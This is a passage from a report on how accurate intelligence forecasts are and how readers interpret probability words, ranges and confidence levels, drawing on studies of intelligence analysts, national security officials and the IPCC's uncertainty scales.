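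Stastny and Lehner also had to rewrite vague passages as questions that someone could settle. In their invented example, a report warns that one group's actions could lead to "widespread fighting", and the matching question is whether, before a set date, a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. The question is much narrower than the warning, and this narrowing could have made the reports look too alarmist. However, the 28 questions that kept the reports' looser language had about the same average error as the 71 precise ones, so the narrowing can't be the whole explanation.

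The study is therefore weak evidence of what the authors believed, but better evidence of what readers could learn from the reports, which matters more to anyone who has to act on them.

Political scientist Nicholas Miller scored US judgments about which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons, using seven estimates from 1957 to 1966. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* reports that 54 of the 253 judgments, or 21 percent, were too vague to test. Of the other 199, 78 percent were right, by the same yes-or-no measure on which the Canadians scored 94 percent.

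That average covers two periods with very different accuracy. In 1957 and 1958, the analysts were right 49 percent of the time, mostly because they predicted nuclear programs that never came. From 1960 to 1966, they were right 87 percent of the time. Judgments scored as 75 percent likely came true 35 percent of the time in the early estimates and 76 percent of the time in the later ones. For forecasts scored as certain, the figures were 43 percent and 94 percent.

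Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early mistakes. He tests several other explanations, and most fit poorly. For instance, the new Corona spy satellites mainly photographed countries other than those where the forecasts improved. The analysts did not become vaguer either, since the share of untestable judgments was slightly higher in the 1950s. However, the 199 judgments are not independent, because the estimates repeatedly covered the same countries. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each, so one change of mind about Japan could improve several scores.

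Sherman Kent's office produced these estimates, but his 1964 essay on likelihood terms cannot have caused the improvement, which had happened by 1960.

### Nearly 1,900 officials and a survey

The largest body of evidence comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), which reports 63,130 assessments by 1,894 national security officials surveyed at four military colleges and schools in North America and Europe. The officials came from more than forty NATO member and partner countries, and about three quarters were serving in the military. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

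The officials were very overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true about 58 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they expressed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped.

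Officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent, when they should have totaled at most 100.

Using words instead of numbers made little difference to accuracy. When officials answered with terms from a US intelligence scale, their "almost certain" answers were right 68 percent of the time.

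A short warning about overconfidence made officials' estimates more accurate. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a page about how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took them two minutes on average. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read it. Nearly all the improvement came from making less extreme estimates. The officials who read the page would still have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

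The studies' results differ greatly, even for forecasts of similar strength. The figures for volunteers come from the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament Tetlock and Mellers describe.

| Forecasts | Stated or inferred probability | How often true |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts, 2005–2011 | 75% | Roughly 90%, judging by the correction |
| Ten published products (Lehner and colleagues) | 80% | 82% |
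| US proliferation estimates, 1957–1958 | 75% | 35% |
| US proliferation estimates, 1960–1966 | 75% | 76% |
| US classified reports, 2012–2014, as others read them | 60–80% | 33% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 80% | 75% |
| Officials in Friedman's survey | 80% | 55% |

Effort is the most obvious difference that might explain why Canadian analysts were too cautious and surveyed officials were much too sure. An official answering 40 questions in one sitting gives first impressions. An analyst spends days or weeks on a familiar subject, consults colleagues, and has to satisfy a manager who may ask why a probability is so high. Friedman accepts that his results measure intuition rather than finished analysis, but argues that they still matter because first impressions influence later judgment and senior officials often decide without a formal assessment.

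The choice of questions also affects how accurate a group looks. Analysts can partly choose what they forecast, and can write "might" when they have no idea. The officials Friedman surveyed had to give a probability for every statement, including those on subjects they knew nothing about. Survey writers may also prefer facts that surprise people, which would make any group look overconfident.

Review doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Group discussion can correct one person's error, but it can also push people who already agree toward more extreme views. The proliferation estimates of 1957 and 1958 went through the same Board as the later ones and were still badly overconfident. To separate the effects of review, expertise and question choice, researchers would have to give the same questions to individuals working alone and to analysts following their normal procedures. Mandel has proposed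 similar trials.

### The cost of rounding to a word

When an analyst who thinks an event is 62 percent likely writes only "likely", the reader loses some information. Friedman and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts that Good Judgment Project volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each number with the midpoint of the range its label covers (under ICD 203, 62 percent becomes 67.5 percent) and recalculated the Brier scores.

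Rounding usually made the volunteers' forecasts worse. If their fine distinctions had been noise, rounding would have done no harm and might have helped by making extreme estimates less extreme. The table shows the median increase in the Brier score across questions. "Superforecasters" were the top 2 percent of performers each year.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
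| The seven bands of ICD 203 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Even the official seven bands consistently lose accuracy, as Friedman and colleagues emphasize, but the loss is tiny. The median Brier score for all forecasters was 0.121, so a 0.9 percent increase raises it by about 0.001. Superforecasters had a larger mean loss, 6.1 percent, but their scores were so low that even a small absolute change is a large percentage.

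ICD 203 does better than seven equal bands because its outermost bands are narrow. With equal bands, a 2 percent forecast would fall in the band from 0 to 14 percent and be rounded to about 7 percent. For rare but serious events, the difference between 2 and 7 percent could change a decision.

The two- and three-band results are more troubling. Two bands correspond to phrases such as "we judge" with no likelihood term. Three bands correspond to using "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence in place of a probability, as analysts sometimes do. The three-band result is a good reason to avoid using a confidence level as a likelihood term, but it doesn't show whether a confidence level is useful alongside one.

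After Friedman and colleagues allowed for overall accuracy, practice, teamwork and an hour of training predicted who could make finer distinctions, but education and numeracy test scores did not. The benefit of precision therefore did not depend on being a "mathematician" in Kent's sense. All these forecasts were about fairly near events, on average 76 days away, so the results may not apply to judgments about events years away.

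The calculation also assumes that readers interpret each word as the midpoint of its official band. Readers who use their own definitions will lose more accuracy.

### Do confidence levels track accuracy?

No published study appears to have tested whether "high confidence" judgments prove right more often than "low confidence" ones. Intelligence agencies have used these labels for more than twenty years in some of their most consequential reports, but outsiders can judge them only by individual cases, such as the assessment of Iraq's weapons.

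The large accuracy studies score probabilities, so they do not show how accurate confidence levels are. Stastny and Lehner wrote a sample passage to show what US reports are like. In it, analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of violence, but they use no standard likelihood term. Readers had to convert this language into one number, so the study could not examine the confidence level separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments tested whether people can distinguish different meanings of confidence, not whether their confidence ratings are accurate.

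Some indirect evidence suggests that a confidence rating could be informative. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) graded 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces against seven of the standards in ICD 203, including how well each report described its sources and explained its uncertainty. Reports whose predictions succeeded were more rigorous than those whose predictions failed, but rigor was only weakly linked to the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Manger and van der Weide also did the grading themselves after the deadlines for the predictions had passed, so knowing how events turned out may have affected some grades, whereas an analyst has to assign a confidence level beforehand.

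The Canadian data support the same conclusion, since forecasts that experts rated as easier had better discrimination than those they rated as harder. However, the experts also made these ratings after the fact. In Friedman's survey, the officials who gave the most extreme probabilities tended to be the least accurate. This is a reason not to rely on how sure someone feels, though a confidence level is supposed to describe the evidence instead.

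A direct test of confidence labels would have to compare judgments with the same likelihood term. Suppose analysts give 100 high-confidence judgments a 90 percent chance each and 100 low-confidence judgments a 60 percent chance each. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second come true, the probabilities already account for the difference, so the result doesn't show that the confidence labels added any information.

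If analysts are well calibrated, about 70 percent of the judgments they give a 70 percent probability will come true, whatever the confidence level. Confidence labels could still be useful if they showed which estimates were likely to change. If 70 percent of the high-confidence judgments came true but only 50 percent of the low-confidence ones did, readers should treat a low-confidence "70 percent" as closer to even odds.

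An agency would need roughly 350 judgments at each confidence level, all with about the same stated probability, for the test to reliably detect a difference between 70 and 60 percent. It would also have to record each later change in the estimate, since final outcomes alone could not show which judgments had been likely to change.

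## Experiments on how people write and read the labels

Kent had no answer when the "poets" objected that many readers would ignore his table of definitions. Since 1964, the year Kent published his essay, researchers have been testing how readers understand these terms. They have run fewer experiments on confidence levels, and those results are less encouraging.

### What the words meant in 1964

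In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officers on policy staffs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The questionnaire listed 41 expressions, with no official definitions, and asked what chance out of 100 each one conveyed. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of respondents answered within 10 points of the most common answer.

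Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. Agreement was good on "probably" and "almost certainly" but poor on "possibly" and most of the verbs analysts used to soften a judgment.

| Expression | Most common answer: analysts | Most common answer: policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
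| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Believe | 70 | 70 | 55% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% | 55% |

The analysts disagreed widely about "serious possibility", the phrase that had alarmed Kent in 1951. Their answers ran from about 25 to 95, with two separate peaks. The result for "possibly" is partly an artifact, because when an analyst answered with a range, Wark recorded its average. Kent took "possible" to cover anything from 10 to 90, which Wark would have recorded as 50.

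Wark reported that policy officers consistently read the expressions as less probable than analysts did. Their figures were 5 points lower for "probably" and 10 points lower for "highly likely", but they matched the analysts' figures for several other terms and were higher for "serious possibility". A gap of 5 or 10 points would seldom change a decision.

The survey probably overstates agreement. It counted two people as agreeing even if one took "probably" to mean 65 percent and the other 85 percent. Wark also suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions never returned the questionnaire, so they were probably underrepresented. The survey also presented some expressions in sentences from real reports, and the most common answers were close to those for the expressions alone. But agreement was much lower when the estimate was hard to pick out of a long sentence with phrases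 such as "might indicate". Only 18 percent of analysts gave similar odds for one such sentence about a government's weapons plans.

### Definitions built from usage

Kent's scheme and ICD 203 prescribe ranges that users have to learn. An agency could instead measure what people already mean by the words and write the definitions to match. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015) with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on a training course. The analysts rated how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent, fitted each of eight terms. The researchers averaged the ratings into a curve for each term and put the boundary between neighboring terms where their curves crossed.

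They then tested the new ranges on 27 British analysts. On average, 79 percent of the analysts' interpretations fell within the new ranges. The figure was 53 percent for the US ranges (the same as those in ICD 203) and 56 percent for the ranges used by Defence Intelligence, part of the UK Ministry of Defence. For most terms, the analysts' interpretations fitted the US ranges better than the British ones. A simpler version of the method, which used only the single probability that best fitted each term, reached 58 percent, hardly better than the official ranges.

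The official scales did worst at the ends. The Canadian analysts' best-fitting probability averaged 83 percent for "very likely" and 84 percent for "almost certainly", so the analysts barely distinguished two terms that ICD 203 separates at 95 percent. "Remote chance" averaged 23 percent, with a standard deviation of 31 points, although its official range is 1 to 5 percent.

Part of the improvement comes from making the ranges wider. If a reader takes "remote chance" to mean 10 percent, that answer falls outside a range of 1 to 5 percent but inside one of 0 to 15. A scale with one term covering every probability would score 100 percent but give readers no information. The narrow official ranges at the ends of the scale let analysts separate small risks from tiny ones, but if readers can't tell the difference from the words, the analyst has to print the number.

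Ho and colleagues found the same pattern among the public, using terms from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent, but more than 300 Americans used it for anything from about 75 percent up. Ranges based on the Americans' answers contained 50 percent of British readers' best estimates and 45 percent of Australian readers', compared with 27 and 25 percent for the IPCC's ranges. Even the ranges based on ordinary usage missed at least half of the estimates, because ordinary usage varies so much.

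### Printing the range beside the word

An easier remedy is to keep the official definitions and put them where readers will see them, as in "likely (55–80%)". David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, in which one group could click a link to the table of definitions and another saw the range in brackets after each term. With the link, 27 percent of best estimates fell within the official range, compared with 40 percent with the brackets. Readers given the link opened it only about one time in eight.

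The IPCC's definitions may have made this harder than necessary because they overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66 percent, including probabilities that also count as "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ICD 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight statements from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind.

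The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent in ICD 203. If a participant took it to mean 1 to 15 percent, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent for people who saw only the words and 66 percent for those who saw the range in brackets. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less.

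This measure penalizes a reader for being precise. Someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45 to 55 percent scores only 50 percent, even though that interpretation falls entirely within the official range of 40 to 60. Mandel and Irwin corrected for this in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of the same data. Every format scored higher, but the advantage of the brackets remained.

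If readers understand the probability from the numeric range, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. Participants looked at NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. They then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians that expressed the probability with the word, the range, or both.

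| Scale tested | Measure | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Best estimates in range | 27% (with link to table) | 40% | not tested |
| ICD 203 | Average overlap | 32% | 66% | not tested |
| NATO | Best estimates in range | 40% (after seeing table) | 69% | 69% |

Adding the word to the range didn't help. People who saw only the word did badly, even though they had just seen the definitions. Their median reading was about 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely". More than a third of them answered between 49 and 51 percent, perhaps to say that they didn't know. The scenario may have encouraged this, since it asked about the chance that *half* the civilians would survive or die, and "half" was the only hint of a percentage in the word-only forecast. With those answers removed, the medians moved into the official ranges.

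About three in ten people gave a best estimate outside a range printed in the sentence they read. Some may have been careless or doubted the forecast. Mandel and Irwin found that better agreement correlated only weakly with higher scores on tests of numeracy and verbal reasoning.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports Budescu's finding that people reading probability words consistently underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. An official who reads only the words may therefore worry too much about a remote danger and prepare too little for an almost certain one.

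A person or language model that shortens a report can undo the benefit of the brackets by keeping "likely" and deleting "(55–80%)". All of these experiments used human readers, so they cannot show how language models interpret the terms. An agency that uses a model to write summaries could check whether they change readers' estimates by giving some officials the original reports and others the summaries, then asking both groups for the probability of each event.

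### Numbers and the decision to act

Even if numbers help people agree on what an estimate means, they could lead officials to make worse decisions. The usual fear is that "65 percent" looks scientific, so officials will take more risks based on it or stop asking for better information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials at US military colleges and 3,017 online participants.

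In the first experiment, people read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Half saw the probabilities as standard terms and half as percentages. They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

Numbers did not increase support for action in any group. The main group of 208 officials supported the operations about equally in both formats, and the difference of 0.10 points could easily be chance. Support among online participants was 0.45 points lower with numbers. A second group of 199 officials, who read only the hostage scenario, showed the largest effect. Their support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The main group and the online participants were also more willing to wait when they saw numbers.

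The percentages may have described a slightly worse plan than the words did, however. Friedman and colleagues translated "likely" as 65 percent and "very likely" as 80 percent. In the middle version of the hostage scenario, those were the chances that the hostages were in the compound and that soldiers could rescue them if so, which makes the overall chance of success 52 percent. The British analysts in the study by Ho and colleagues thought 74 and 83 percent fitted the same words best, which would make it about 61 percent. Some of the extra caution among participants who saw percentages could therefore come from the translation, although those who saw words also saw them spaced evenly along a scale, which may have brought their interpretations closer to the official ones. The experiment is good evidence that numbers don't make people reckless, but weaker evidence that they make people careful.

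Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. For example, "the raid is unlikely to succeed" sounds like a reason to call it off, whereas "the raid has a 35 percent chance of success" leaves the official to decide whether 35 percent is enough, which is supposed to be the official's job rather than the analyst's.

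People made less accurate estimates when they used numbers instead of words. In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the main group of officials and 1,561 online participants 35 questions about world affairs. Participants answered either in percentages or in seven standard terms. To score both formats, the researchers gave each term the average number that other participants had assigned on the same question. Brier scores were worse for participants who used percentages, by 14 percent among officials and 11 percent online.

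The reason was overconfidence. Officials' percentages averaged 26 points from 50, while their verbal answers were equivalent to 19 points from 50. People can easily type "95" or "100", whereas a term such as "very likely" translates to a less extreme number. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers translated the words into numbers, and two other methods of translation reduced it to between 6 and 8 percent for officials.

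The gap came mostly from the weakest forecasters. Among people with better than median scores, the two formats produced no significant difference. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that officials in Friedman's later survey made more accurate estimates after reading a short warning about overconfidence, so the problem also looks correctable. An agency that wants its analysts to write percentages should therefore train them first.

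### Do readers understand confidence levels?

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to the three meanings of confidence: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far the estimate might change. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three short scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a possible plot against airliners. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart. It then described the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of the estimate changing, each in a favorable or an unfavorable version chosen at random.

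The table shows how much each change moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Change in the scenario | Support for acting | Willingness to wait | Action is ethically problematic | Action is hard to defend publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points more favorable | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| A lot of reliable evidence, not a little | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Minimal disagreement, not significant | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
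| Estimate not expected to change much | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

All three meanings mattered. Together, the favorable descriptions raised support for acting by about 0.9 points, slightly more than a 15-percentage-point increase in probability did. The effect of better evidence on support fell just short of statistical significance, and the last two figures in the bottom row are too small to distinguish from zero.

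Officials also used the information sensibly, in that they were most willing to wait when the estimate might change. Disagreement among the analysts made little difference in that case. When the estimate was unlikely to change, significant disagreement raised willingness to wait from 4.31 to 5.01. Officials may have hoped the analysts would settle their differences.

The officials seem to have treated at least one kind of confidence, how likely the estimate was to change, as separate information rather than as a lower probability, though the measured effects are imprecise. If they had simply lowered the probability whenever the description was unfavorable, each row of the table would show the same pattern as the first, with smaller effects. The bottom row shows a different pattern. A more favorable probability affected support for acting more than willingness to wait, while the prospect of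 the estimate changing affected willingness to wait about twice as much as support for acting.

A second experiment tested whether people can distinguish the three meanings when writing ratings themselves. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 online participants to make ten political forecasts each and to rate, on five-point scales, how well they could defend the estimate with reliable information, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much further study might change their answer. Participants gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. The differences also made sense. For example, participants thought they had plenty of reliable information about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election, but that reasonable people could disagree. They thought they had very little reliable information about whether US forces would capture or kill the leader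 of al-Qaeda.

The participants did not keep confidence entirely separate from probability. They rated their evidence as better the further their estimate was from 50 percent. Other things equal, someone who was certain rated their evidence about one point higher than someone who estimated 50 percent. That could be reasonable, because good evidence often justifies a more extreme estimate. It could also mean that people who feel sure assume they have good grounds.

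Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, used the labels "high", "moderate" and "low", which neither of the experiments above did, and her participants struggled. In the first two of her three experiments, 275 and then 796 people read about three overseas military operations. Some saw only a likelihood term and a confidence level. Others also saw a table of definitions, a table whose ranges varied with the confidence level, or a numerical range in the text that varied the same way.

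The tables and printed ranges helped people interpret the likelihood terms but not the confidence levels. A reader who understands "low confidence" should allow for a wider range of probabilities, and perhaps be slower to approve an operation. Participants did not adjust their ranges or decisions appropriately, even when the definitions partly explained how. In a third experiment with 510 people, Duke found that explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty made participants' approval of the operation better match the confidence level.

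Together with Friedman and Zeckhauser's results, this suggests that readers can use the information behind a confidence level but get little from the label alone. "We have one source and expect photographs on Thursday" helps an official decide whether to wait, ask for a second opinion or prepare a public defense, while "We have low confidence" does not. The comparison is indirect, because Friedman and Zeckhauser tested officials and the two studies measured different things, but it supports ICD 203's requirement that analysts explain the causes of their uncertainty.

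Everyday language may be part of the difficulty. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* reports experiments in which people who completed sentences about confidence tended to think about what they knew, while sentences about likelihood made them think about chance. When asked to put numbers on such statements, they relied on a feeling of knowing for confidence and on frequencies for likelihood. Intelligence agencies also want a confidence level to be about knowledge, but a feeling of knowing is a feeling that the claim is true. A reader who brings that meaning to an intelligence report will take "low confidence" as a sign that the analyst doubts the judgment.

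It is still unclear how often readers treat low confidence as low probability. Either of two mistakes could explain why Duke's participants failed to widen their ranges. They could have ignored the label, or they could have shifted the whole range down. The clearest examples of people treating low confidence as doubt come from public arguments, such as the one over DIA's 2025 assessment of the strikes on Iran, in which officials had a motive to read the label that way. A direct test would give two groups the same likelihood term, labeled high confidence for one group and low confidence for the other, and compare their best estimates. If the low-confidence group's estimates moved toward 50 percent, that might be a reasonable response to weak evidence. If their estimates for "very unlikely" fell even lower, they would be treating low confidence as low probability.

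### Short scenarios and real decisions

Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against using survey experiments to predict how many officials would support a real operation. A survey can't reproduce the pressures on a president deciding on a raid, who has to consider allies, lawyers, rivals and a press office. Survey experiments are better at showing whether changing one sentence changes the response.

Even then, a short scenario probably exaggerates the effect. The War College officials had only a few facts to consider, including the description of the evidence, whereas a twenty-page estimate would contain hundreds. They also rated their agreement with statements about a proposal, and a quarter-point shift on a seven-point scale might never change an actual decision.

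Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that inattention makes their findings more convincing, because people who skim a survey are less likely to respond to subtle distinctions. That reasoning supports experiments that find an effect, but it weakens Duke's, where careless readers could make a confidence level look less useful than it is. An official with lives at stake would read more closely and could ask the analyst what "low confidence" meant. Obama did something similar when he asked why his advisers' estimates about Abbottabad differed.

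Officials also read reports from the same offices for years, while the participants in these experiments saw a scale once. But familiarity may help less than hoped. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters learn fixed definitions for their terms, yet their interpretations still vary as much as other people's when the context changes. People also read the same word differently depending on how serious the outcome would be, so "unlikely" may mean one thing when it describes a war and another when it describes a trade dispute.

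The choice of participants is a smaller concern for the research on numbers and words, because Friedman and colleagues found that officials and online participants responded to the two formats in broadly similar ways, although the officials made much better estimates. Nobody has shown that the two groups also respond similarly to confidence levels, which officials encounter at work and most of the public does not.

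An intelligence agency could avoid many of these problems by testing its own readers. It could print ranges in a random half of the copies of a routine report, then ask a few recipients the next day what probability they remembered. DIA came close in 1976, when it added percentages to real notices and asked readers whether the figures were useful, but it never checked what they had understood.

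## Uncertainty labels in climate science and AI safety reports

Experiments show how people read a single labeled sentence, but report writers have to choose labels under deadlines, among colleagues who disagree, for readers who may object. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, has a long public record of doing this. It first tried to standardize its uncertainty terms in its third report, in 2001. Its authors work in fields from atmospheric physics to economics. AI safety claims also rest on a mixture of measurements, theory, surveys and assumptions about human behavior, so in that respect the IPCC is a closer precedent than an intelligence agency.

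### How the IPCC sets a confidence level

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) wrote the current rules, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the IPCC kept the framework for its sixth report. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding on a three-by-three grid, and confidence rises toward the corner where robust evidence meets high agreement. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high.

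No formula converts a square on the grid into a confidence level. If two teams both find medium evidence and high agreement, one could write "medium confidence" and the other "high confidence". To make such choices checkable, the note calls for each team to include a "traceable account" in its chapter, explaining how it weighed the evidence and the agreement.

The two ratings correspond roughly to the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion, two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three meanings of confidence. Neither rating covers the third, how far an estimate might move with more research. This matters less for a panel that reports every several years than for an official deciding whether to wait a week for more information.

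The definition of confidence is less clear than the grid. Mastrandrea and colleagues define it as confidence "in the validity of a finding", which sounds like a belief that the finding is true, but they also tell authors not to interpret confidence probabilistically. ICD 203 similarly shifts between confidence in a judgment and confidence in its basis.

The note also suggests that authors each write down their own view of the uncertainty before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident. This would have helped Sherman Kent's colleagues in 1951. When one finding depends on another, the note advises authors to evaluate the certainty of each separately. The US judgment that the Syrian reactor was "part of a nuclear weapons program" combined two such claims.

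### When a likelihood term is added

IPCC authors use a likelihood term only when they can estimate a finding's probability from statistics, models or a survey of experts.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

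Because the ranges overlap, an author who thinks something is 97 percent probable can truthfully call it likely, but a reader who knows the scale would expect a stronger term.

If authors can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction or the order of magnitude, they can add a confidence level. If they can give a range, they should attach a likelihood to it where possible, and if they have a full probability distribution, they should present that.

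Most findings, then, carry either a confidence level or a likelihood. The note says that authors should assign a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and that they need not then state the confidence level. A "very likely" on its own in an IPCC report is therefore supposed to mean that the probability is at least 90 percent and that the evidence is good.

Unlike an analyst bound by ICD 203, a climate scientist with little evidence can decline to give odds, much as Kent's analysts could write "possible" without attaching a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

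Authors who decline to give odds avoid false precision, but they can leave readers without help on the outcomes they most need to prepare for. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, gives the example of the polar ice sheets. The fourth report did not assess the possible rapid flow of ice into the sea, though it noted the omission. A city planning its levees needs to know about the high end of projected sea-level rise as well as the middle. The 2010 note responded to this kind of problem by encouraging authors to report on unlikely outcomes with severe effects.

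### High confidence in claims nobody could refute

The confidence scale used to have numbers. In the fourth report (2007), "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10, and "very low" less than 1 in 10. Readers had two probability scales that used different words, as US officials did with the "Confidence Level Table" of 1984.

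*Climate change assessments*, a review by the InterAcademy Council (2010), which represents national science academies, found that the IPCC's three working groups had each used the scales differently. The physical scientists relied mainly on likelihood, the group on impacts and adaptation relied on confidence, and the group on reducing emissions used only ratings of evidence and agreement.

Some labels broke the IPCC's own rules. The claim that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020 had a "high confidence" label but rested on a small number of unpublished studies. The reviewers also noticed that "up to" makes the claim nearly impossible to disprove, since a fall of 1 percent would satisfy it. Another claim, labeled "very high confidence", was that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change", with no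 date, size or scenario given. The reviewers thought such statements might well be true but should not carry a probability, because a label of near certainty makes a vague sentence look like a finding.

The InterAcademy Council also questioned the need for two scales. It observed that one could have very high confidence that a roll of two fair dice is extremely unlikely to give two sixes, but that it would be simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. This objection holds for fair dice, whose odds are known, and for a confidence scale that is itself made of probabilities. It is less persuasive against a scale that describes evidence, because someone who suspects that the dice are loaded, but has never seen them rolled, might give the same odds based on much weaker evidence.

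The report's best-known error shows a limit of any labeling scheme. The impacts group wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. One reviewer of the second draft pointed out that, according to the next sentence, the glaciers would only shrink to 100,000 square kilometers by that year. Another reviewer cited research on glaciers that were growing. The group changed nothing. A better definition of "very high" or a separate confidence level would not have helped unless someone had made the group answer the comments.

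The IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence scale that year and asked all three groups to follow the same note.

### How consistently authors use the scales

IPCC authors have come to use the labels often, but they favor one kind over the other. Their summaries for policymakers averaged about 4 uncertainty terms a page in the fourth report and about 11 in the two 2019 special reports, on land and on the oceans and ice. Confidence levels made up 94 percent of those terms in the land summary and more than 98 percent in the oceans summary.

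Habit explains some of the variation. In the 2018 special report on warming of 1.5 °C, one chapter contained 71 percent of all the likelihood terms and had nearly half of the authors who had previously worked in the physical science group. The evidence in that chapter may also have been more quantitative, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Other departures are clearly mistakes, such as the 2019 land report's statement that large shifts in crop choice "will likely be necessary". "Likely" doesn't reflect an estimated probability there, but readers could infer one from the official table.

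Weakly supported findings are fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries that officials read. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) notes that final reports largely exclude "very low confidence" statements. The 2010 note encourages this by reserving low confidence for areas of major concern. Authors have also said in interviews that space is short and that governments ask why they are being told things the scientists don't know. Leaving out these findings is sensible in a summary of what is established, but it would be dangerous in a warning document, where the poorly understood threat may be the one that matters.

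Authors also disagree about how the scales fit together. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, describe earlier interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. The fifth report's findings on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, show why it matters:

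- Climate sensitivity is likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be greater than 6 °C (medium confidence).

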